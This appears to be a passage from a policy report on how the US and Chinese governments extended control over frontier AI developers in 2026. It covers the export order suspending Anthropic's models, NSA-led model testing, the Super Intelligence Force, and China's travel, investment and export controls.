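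A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick that night and pointed out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Export law does not give the Commerce Department a general power to recall American software from American customers. The ban on foreign users had the same effect as a recall because Anthropic could not separate them from American users. If AI companies start verifying their users' nationality, a similar order would leave American customers connected, and the government would need another law to withdraw a model completely.

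### Does export law cover the use of a model?

Some lawyers think the order was an ordinary use of the law. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless points out that export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and argues that a frontier model with military uses is exactly what they are for. On this reading, officials who suspect a dangerous leak should stop the exports first and settle the technical argument afterwards.

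Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal authority plausible but separates three things the government might be trying to control:

| What the government controls | Fit with export law | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Good, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees, since customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to make or use a controlled item | Foreigners, for certain kinds of request |
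| Any use of the model | Doubtful | All foreigners |

The order covered any use of the models, which is the hardest of the three to defend. The essay in Harvard Law Review argues that customers who type a question and get an answer have not received the model's technology, because they never see its weights or code. The bureau itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

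The Commerce Department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the possibility of laborious copying doesn't seem to be enough for the deemed-export rule to apply. Engineers can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code, the version people write and read, from the version computers run, yet the rule covers only the source code.

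The regulation Lutnick cited also fits poorly. It covers military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, but he also barred civilians from countries such as Denmark, and he did not identify the military use he feared. The rules also exempt some software that is already widely available, which reflects free-speech concerns that courts raised about encryption code in the 1990s. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

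In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein thinks the House passed it because existing law had not traditionally covered such use. Lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, so this is only modest evidence that existing law doesn't cover remote use. Still, the order seems more likely than not to have stretched the law, at least for people who only typed questions into the model. The government has a much stronger case for restricting access to the weights.

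According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion, a litigation-software startup that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the 2018 act. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on it. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A plaintiff mainly has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

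### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the order because his department holds the legal power to issue it, but Axios reported that he called Amodei that Friday at Trump's direction. Bessent, who had been warning about Anthropic's models since April, heard from Jassy first and argued with Amodei on the phone. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, also pressed Amodei. Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross are all civilians outside the security agencies.

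The NSA influenced the decision behind the scenes. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the agency about Amazon's findings, which was part of why Bessent and Cairncross felt they had "proof". The NSA may also have wanted the controls before anyone knew about those findings. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

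The reason was apparently a dispute over who could use an earlier Mythos model. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get access, and the company then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the firm, denied having links to China. If the Post is right, Amazon's warning gave the NSA an opportunity to get something it already wanted.

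There is less reason to blame the Pentagon. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but no account describes him as involved in it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks had clashed with the company too, so his denial doesn't settle the matter.

The White House probably made the decision, with Bessent pushing for it and the NSA advising, while Commerce supplied the legal authority. Most of this account comes from unnamed people who had reasons to defend what they had done. Nobody has published the NSA's assessment or shown that Trump would have acted without it. Because CAISI and the NSA agreed, the episode also doesn't show whether civilian officials could have overruled the NSA. The best test would have been a case where CAISI accepted Anthropic's first fixes and the NSA did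 not.

### What the order means for the forecast

For 18 days the government controlled access to two frontier models, citing national security. This is good evidence for the part of the forecasts that predicts growing state control. Before June, it was reasonable to doubt that an administration so hostile to regulation would take a popular commercial product away from its users within three days of launch.

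The order is weaker evidence that security agencies will be in charge. A civilian department issued and withdrew it, and the NSA gained no legal power over Anthropic. The quick withdrawal also suggests that officials wanted a repair and some promises rather than lasting control of the company. But Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future releases remained in place after the order ended.

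A permanent license requirement for frontier models would give the military a larger role than the June order did. Commerce normally shares license applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments, which can object and appeal to higher officials. If every new model needed an export license, the Pentagon would have a formal say in each release, even though Commerce, a civilian department, ran the system.

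No second order against an AI model has become public. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an October analysis written for Congress by Harris and Cho, mentions only the June order. Such orders are sent as confidential letters, so a company could have received one about an unreleased model without outsiders knowing, but another worldwide shutdown would have been hard to hide.

The government has since tightened export controls on chips instead. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers advanced chips bound for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule avoids the legal problem with the June order because it requires a license for shipping the chips, not for using them over the internet. Commerce again did not decide alone. The Bureau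 of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, with writing the rule.

Officials may not need another order to restrict a model. In June an official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. This was only a request, but in early July the model was still on hold while OpenAI had daily technical talks with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

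A person familiar with the June order told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after it. If that is right, the government could keep much of its power over releases without sending a second letter. The clearest test would come if a company released a model over officials' objections, because officials would then have to use the power again or let the model stay online.

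## NSA model testing and the Super Intelligence Force

Officials can raise technical objections to a new model only if someone in the government has examined it. In October 2024, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department was mainly responsible for doing so. During 2026, the NSA gained the power to decide which models need a closer look, the White House increased its control over the civilian office, and Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of coordinating AI policy. These changes are a more direct test of the forecasts than the export order was, because they concern which part of the government has power over AI companies.

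### Who tested what in 2024

President Biden divided the work of testing AI models among federal agencies in a National Security Memorandum on 24 October 2024. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's "primary" point of contact with private AI developers, according to Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024).

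The institute would run voluntary, unclassified tests before and after release to see whether a model could help someone hack computers or make biological or chemical weapons. The Energy Department would test for nuclear dangers and report to the president every year, according to the American Institute of Physics. The NSA, in coordination with the institute, would develop classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks.

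The division of testing between the NSA and the civilian institute roughly followed access to classified information. Anyone can check whether a model finds a publicly known flaw in a web browser, but checking whether it finds flaws that only the NSA knows about requires a security clearance. Even so, a company with a new model was supposed to contact the civilian institute first.

The NSA had a testing role before Trump returned to office, so its role in 2026 is not by itself evidence of a transfer. Such evidence has to come from changes in who leads, who decides and whom the companies deal with.

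### The civilian tester loses ground

The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In 2025 Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety", but the testing continued. On 5 May 2026, a month after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses a request.

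Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said CAISI was short of people and computing power, and she thought the testing agreements might help by bringing in resources (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. So the need for secrecy did not by itself require moving the work to the NSA. A better argument for moving it is that the NSA has far more experts on hacking.

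White House officials soon told CAISI to take the May announcement down. In early June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out Trump's new order on testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers, since it had worked with CAISI for two years and could not be sure how a replacement would behave.

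CAISI kept evaluating models internally, but outsiders could no longer check its work. A company also can't easily rebut a finding that officials discuss only among themselves.

CAISI's leadership kept changing. In April a former Anthropic researcher became director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. In autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's new term for AI. Its budget is still $10 million a year.

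On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. In November two former officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

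An informal reporting line doesn't change the law. Commerce still has the budget and the formal responsibility, but someone at the White House may decide what the testers work on and who sees the results. Critics told the AP that findings might be softened to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross runs an intelligence agency or a military command, so the change shifts influence from a department to the president's staff, not to the security agencies.

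### The memo that replaced Biden's

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum. This ended the institute's designation as the companies' main contact. The new memo names no replacement and doesn't mention CAISI.

The memo tells the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partners may share intelligence about threats, jointly attack models to find weaknesses, vet staff and protect data centers. The memo also tells the NSA and the director of national intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

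CAISI's absence is less striking than it looks, because most of the memo concerns AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves, where a civilian standards office would have a modest role. The partnerships go further and cover the companies' own staff and buildings. Aschenbrenner expects staff vetting and guarded buildings in The Project, and Cheng and Katzke list them as levers, but under the partnerships a company can decline them.

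The memo tells agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense read this as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, with a waiver available for Mythos, which the NSA was using.

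In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House gave other reasons for replacing Biden's memorandum, saying it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military depend on single vendors. Neither complaint is about who should test models. The civilian office's loss of its formal position may have been a side effect, or officials may have preferred not to publicize it.

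### How the voluntary testing program works

Trump created the program three days before the memo, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the program and told them to consult White House officials and NIST. The Commerce Department, which had led testing under Biden, became one of several offices to consult.

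A company that takes part would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides what qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, CISA and others.
3. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
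4. The company and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company planned to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 May and to everyone on 1 July, the government could have it from the beginning of April.

The order gives the NSA a leading role in testing but doesn't assign all of it to one agency, and CNA describes CAISSI as playing a part too. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not meet it. Any testing for biological dangers would have to happen elsewhere, for instance under CAISSI's own agreements with the companies.

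If the NSA published its test questions, companies could train on them, and foreign spies might learn what flaws the agency looks for. But while the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly.

The order does not let the NSA delay a model's release, even if tests show the model is dangerous, and under one clause the section does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance. If the NSA found that a model could take over a well-defended bank network without help, the model would become a covered model, the government would get early access, and officials would help pick the first users. Officials who still wanted to stop the release would have to persuade the company or use another law, as they did with the export order against Fable 5.

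A company that lets officials test its model may be supplying the evidence for an order against itself, because testing teaches them much more about what to object to. If it refuses, it may look as if it has something to hide, and it will probably still want federal contracts.

The administration considered going further. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one, which Trump dropped in May, set the access period at 90 days. The final version is some evidence against the takeover forecasts, because the president signed a voluntary scheme even though officials had considered a compulsory one only weeks after Mythos Preview alarmed them.

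The government's say over early users also drew criticism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use it against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic's dispute over which organizations could use Mythos suggests how this might happen. Early access is valuable to the partners, and an administration that dislikes a company could reject its customers one at a time without blocking the model.

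The administration finalized the framework on 3 August and invited companies to discuss it the next day, but gave no details, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports. It had still not published the text five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The companies may therefore have agreed to something different from the program the order describes.

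In August the White House also told developers that the program would exclude models with public weights, which anyone can download and alter. This is an odd gap if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have copied. The exclusion makes more sense if the program is mainly a way for the government to work with a few large companies, or if officials did not want to discourage American open models while Chinese ones were gaining users.

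### What the NSA means by "all the models"

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was talking to developers to get "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He connected the talks to the testing program, but he also spoke about a different purpose, getting new AI tools to the agency's staff faster.

An agency that wants to use every leading model could rent the models from the companies or run copies on its own computers, and models already on sale would usually be enough. Testing every model before release would let the agency see what the public, and perhaps the companies' other customers, had not. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the program was fully running. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, noted that he did not say which companies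 were participating.

The NSA was already trying to become a bigger customer of AI companies. In the spring, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, set up a joint task force to put commercial models on the most highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that a Cyber Command officer leads the task force and that the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. The center is also central to the June memo's partnerships with companies.

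Combining these roles creates a conflict of interest. If a model under test found a serious flaw in a widely used email server, CISA would want the manufacturer to fix it at once, while the NSA might want to use it against a foreign government first. The NSA faced a similar choice over Nicolai's voice scrambler in 1978, when its directorates disagreed. The June order addresses part of the problem by having the Treasury form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order includes no rule for what happens if the agencies disagree about whether to reveal a flaw.

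A civilian tester has no such reason to keep a flaw secret, but it has fewer people who would recognize an important one. The NSA may therefore be better at judging how dangerous a model's hacking ability is, and worse at deciding what the public should hear about it. The agency does sometimes choose to warn people, as it did when it urged its network operators to upgrade in the December statement on cryptography.

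### The White House Accord

Trump's next initiative left most of the checking of AI models to the companies. On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, risk assessments and outside reviews of what their models can do and how they behave. Cyberattacks were among the main concerns.

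The accord currently appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Trump has called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, which may matter a good deal if it depends on federal permission or contracts. The administration has not explained how it will check that companies comply.

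It also makes the government testers' job less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press story what part official testing plays if the biggest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. Companies can limit what those evaluators see. An auditor that a company pays and can dismiss is less independent than CAISI was, even if it has more staff.

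The accord is evidence against the takeover forecasts. After a summer of alarming incidents, the president met with six of the most important people in the industry and asked them to regulate themselves.

### Who sits on the Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton. Trump had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). But the new force is a committee of officials who keep their existing jobs, whereas the Space Force is a military branch that Congress created, with its own troops and budget.

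Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times reports that Vance and Hegseth are also members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Bessent. David Sacks, who held the informal title of AI czar before Clayton, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

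Trump's announcement assigned the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to deal with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. Under the reported charter, the force is to deliver a report within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The report should cover risks to banking, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, along with civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. The force will also consider whether AI labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force will look at what the government could do with its existing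 powers.

The force itself has no publicly known power over companies. It can't license a model, fine a developer or order a test, and El Cronista found no sign that it will enforce the accord, although Clayton has called it a "cop on the beat". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

The Super Intelligence Force has no enforcement power of its own, but its members do. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, the Treasury can impose sanctions, and the Pentagon can cancel contracts. If the force decides that a model is dangerous, one of them may be able to act on that decision. The force could therefore have a lot of influence if the president listens to it.

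### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, led by Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. Blanche said the task force would work with Clayton.

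The task force is aimed mostly at people who would steal or misuse AI, and the June order had already told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted hacking. An AI company may be a victim or a witness in such cases. It could become a defendant if prosecutors accused it of fraud, but a prosecution punishes past conduct and doesn't give the department control over what the company releases next. The connection to Clayton could still bring intelligence officers and prosecutors closer together, which would matter for cases like the recording device at OpenAI.

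### A transfer to intelligence, or a trusted coordinator?

The appointment of national intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which advises the president on AI, looks like what the forecasters predicted. U.S. intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, The Washington Post reported, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. The civilian testing body had meanwhile lost its formal position, its publications and its permanent director. Clayton told CNBC in September that AI is a "national security issue", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

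Another explanation is that Trump picked Clayton because he trusts him, and Clayton happened to be running the intelligence agencies. Clayton is a longtime Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and was the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan in the second. He became director of national intelligence only in August 2026, two months before the force began, and has no background in the technology industry. The previous AI czar was a venture capitalist, so the choice seems to depend on the person and not the agency he runs.

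Clayton's policy statements also fit this explanation better. He rejects a pause in AI development and told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". His model for AI is the way two civilian regulators, the SEC and the Federal Reserve, worked out risk controls with banks. Trump has ruled out federal rules, but Clayton has said the force will look at what Congress could do, so it would be too strong to call Clayton an opponent of all regulation.

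The director of national intelligence doesn't run the NSA from day to day. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and its own director makes the decisions that the June order assigned to the agency. If Trump had wanted to hand the companies over to the intelligence agencies, he could have made the testing compulsory and put those agencies in charge of it. Instead, oversight of the testers moved closer to the White House, and the companies got an accord rather than a testing requirement.

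The trusted-coordinator explanation is more convincing for the Super Intelligence Force, since the force holds no power that could have been transferred to it. In testing, however, some authority has moved to the NSA. In 2024 the agency was to test models for hacking ability in coordination with a civilian institute that dealt with the companies. In 2026 the NSA's director decides which models cross the line, and the civilian office is one of several that officials consult. This change covers only hacking ability and applies only to companies that agree to take part.

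The NSA's influence could also grow without anyone planning it. Clayton will need analysts who understand frontier models, and CAISSI has few. If the intelligence agencies supply the briefings, the force may see AI mostly through classified threat reports, regardless of Clayton's initial views. Ferguson and Kupor have different concerns, but they would have to argue against evidence that their own staff can't check.

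| Body | Part of government | What it does | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Civilian, with growing White House management | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Tester |
| NSA | Security agency | Decides which models qualify for the program, tests them and uses some itself | Tester and customer |
| Super Intelligence Force | Mixed, with an intelligence chair | Advises the president and coordinates agencies | None of its own |
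| White House Accord | None in charge | Records the companies' promises | None |
| Justice Department task force | Civilian law enforcement | Pursues theft, fraud and misuse | None over releases |

The NSA is closest to moving up this scale. It already helps choose early users, much like a gatekeeper, though a company can decline to join the program and choose its own. If the government made the program compulsory, the NSA would have ongoing power over releases, which is arguably the start of a takeover.

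The proposed duty to report breaches could also change the balance between civilian and national-security agencies. If Congress required companies to report to CISA, the civilian side would regularly receive information it now lacks. If the reports went first to the NSA or to Clayton's office, officials there would know more about the companies' failures than any regulator, and companies would get used to contacting them first. Biden's memorandum made the civilian institute the companies' first point of contact.

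## China: the party-state's tightening control of AI developers

While American officials spent 2026 improvising ways to overrule AI companies, Chinese officials already had several, because the Chinese Communist Party directs the government and the armed forces and has long had a presence inside private companies. Scholars call this combination the party-state. It can clearly control China's AI developers, so whether the forecasts come true in China depends on which part of the party-state controls them.

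### The older instruments

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to let it operate. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Its formal role is smaller in private companies, and outsiders rarely learn how much the founder listens to it.

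The state also buys tiny shareholdings with special rights, much like the golden shares on Cheng and Katzke's list. In 2021 an entity backed by a fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to name one of its three directors. The subsidiary held licenses for ByteDance's news and video apps, so the main purpose was probably to control what people saw on them.

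The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the only one of these older instruments that mainly serves the security services. It requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. An intelligence officer could use the law to ask an AI company for a customer's chat records, but not to decide which models the company builds or releases. There is little public evidence of how often anyone uses the law.

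Since August 2023, companies have also had to register generative AI services with the CAC, under a rule it wrote with six other bodies, including the police ministry. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public, and the chatbot must not produce politically forbidden content. On the scale from customer to owner, this makes the CAC a gatekeeper. But the rule does not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. Most of the new controls of 2025 and 2026 govern whether people, companies and model weights can leave the country.

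### Travel limits on researchers

In January 2025, the Chinese startup DeepSeek surprised observers worldwide with a strong, cheap model. Two months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not forbidden it. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* cites data leaks, theft of technology and poaching of staff as the reported reasons.

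The same month, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. If the report is right, a private company was doing what Chinese state firms commonly do with their senior executives. It is not publicly known whether officials told the company to do this.

By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. Founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Officials chose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. In September the requirement spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій*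 (2026), which cites another Bloomberg story.

All these details come from unnamed sources, and the reports do not identify the agencies behind the approvals. The government has published one part of the system. On 15 September new rules allowed exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Border officers under the police ministry enforce such bans, so this is the clearest case of a security body gaining power, though economic officials may still decide who is banned.

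Exit permits give the state influence beyond travel. A founder who needs approval to meet investors in Singapore, or to take a daughter to a foreign university, has a strong reason to please officials in other matters. Cheng and Katzke imagined the American government limiting its researchers' travel in 2027, and China seems to have done it first. The policy could backfire, because ambitious engineers may leave before they become important enough to be stopped. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, said that China had done well at bringing talent home, but that the trips back might now be "one way journeys".

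### The Manus review

Butterfly Effect, a Chinese startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, made Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. After the American investor Benchmark led a funding round, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion.

Chinese agencies had been reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus since January 2026, including the commerce ministry, the antitrust authority and the country's economic planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In March authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to cancel the completed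 purchase. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", NPR's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports.

A person briefed on China's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus told the Financial Times that the order was mostly a warning to others, because a finished deal is hard to reverse. Meta did reverse the deal, and by June it had cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data they had created since the sale (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

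The NDRC could claim authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because Chinese teams had developed its technology in China. Accounts differ on how many of the developers were still in China when Meta bought the company. In IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, says the lesson for founders is that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

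The stated reason was national security, but an economic agency led the review and signed the order. The intelligence services and the military had no visible part in either. The exit bans gave the civilian regulators unusual leverage over the founders, who could not easily contest the case from abroad.

### Foreign money and foreign chips

The Manus case came with wider limits on foreign capital. According to a second-hand report in IBTimes UK, Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance now need government approval before they take American investment, but the government has not published a list of companies that need approval. In early June it published rules that tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The economic planners and the commerce ministry gain most from both measures.

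Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying American chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security holes in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. That September the agency reportedly told China's largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Trump said in 2026 that China had broadly refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's stronger H200 because "they want to develop their own". He has an interest in that explanation, but the market has moved that way, and Chinese firms now account for 41 percent of AI accelerator sales in China, according to the research firm IDC.

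A government racing to superintelligence would presumably want its labs to have the best chips now. Officials who turn down H200s to help local chipmakers are accepting slower AI progress in exchange for eventual independence from foreign chips, which looks more like industrial policy than a crash program.

### The draft controls on frontier models

In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other firms about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. NDRC officials also attended. Three unnamed people described the talks to Reuters, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). One of them said officials had also discussed limiting who may fund AI startups and considered making the theft or leak of AI technology an offense under the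 national security law.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. It would ban the export of six and require licenses for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The banned exports would include AI that writes and alters malicious code, as well as models trained on "core data". Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes core data as data whose leak could do especially serious harm to, for example, political security.

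For frontier models, the license requirement covers the weights and private technical material such as source code and architecture designs. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model
- it ranks among the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety or some other measure

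ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) applies the draft rules' tests to existing models. No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. The ranking test is the vaguest because the draft doesn't name a ranking body, so officials could apply it to almost any successful model.

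Suppose Moonshot trains a new model with three trillion parameters. What it must do depends on how the model reaches foreigners:

| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website or app | No control |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic license |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may get an automatic license |
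| Gives the weights to a foreign company to run | Ordinary license |
| Sells itself to a foreign owner | Registration now, a license once the list is final |

The last row would turn the Manus decision into a general rule. The first row is the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Chinese companies can keep earning money from foreign customers as long as the technology stays under Chinese control. The draft also avoids the American order's main legal weakness because it controls the weights and not their use.

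The public could comment on the list until 15 November, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), and it was still a draft on 17 November. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) cites a Reuters source who thought the government might approve it by the end of 2026. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register any transfer of the listed technologies before it happens. Transfers already under way must be registered too. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks officials want the data before they decide what to license.

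Colville asks whether automatic licenses will be more than paperwork. The ministry promises that companies will be able to export almost as soon as they report, and the system would not cover models that are already public. Even so, a developer would have to notify the ministry before publishing a large model. That would give officials a chance to call the company, and a later revision could replace the automatic license with an ordinary one. In May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court going further and barring public release of the most sensitive frontier models.

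### Which part of the state gains

| Measure | Who acted | Who gains power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against US travel, March 2025 | Unspecified authorities | Unclear | Unnamed sources |
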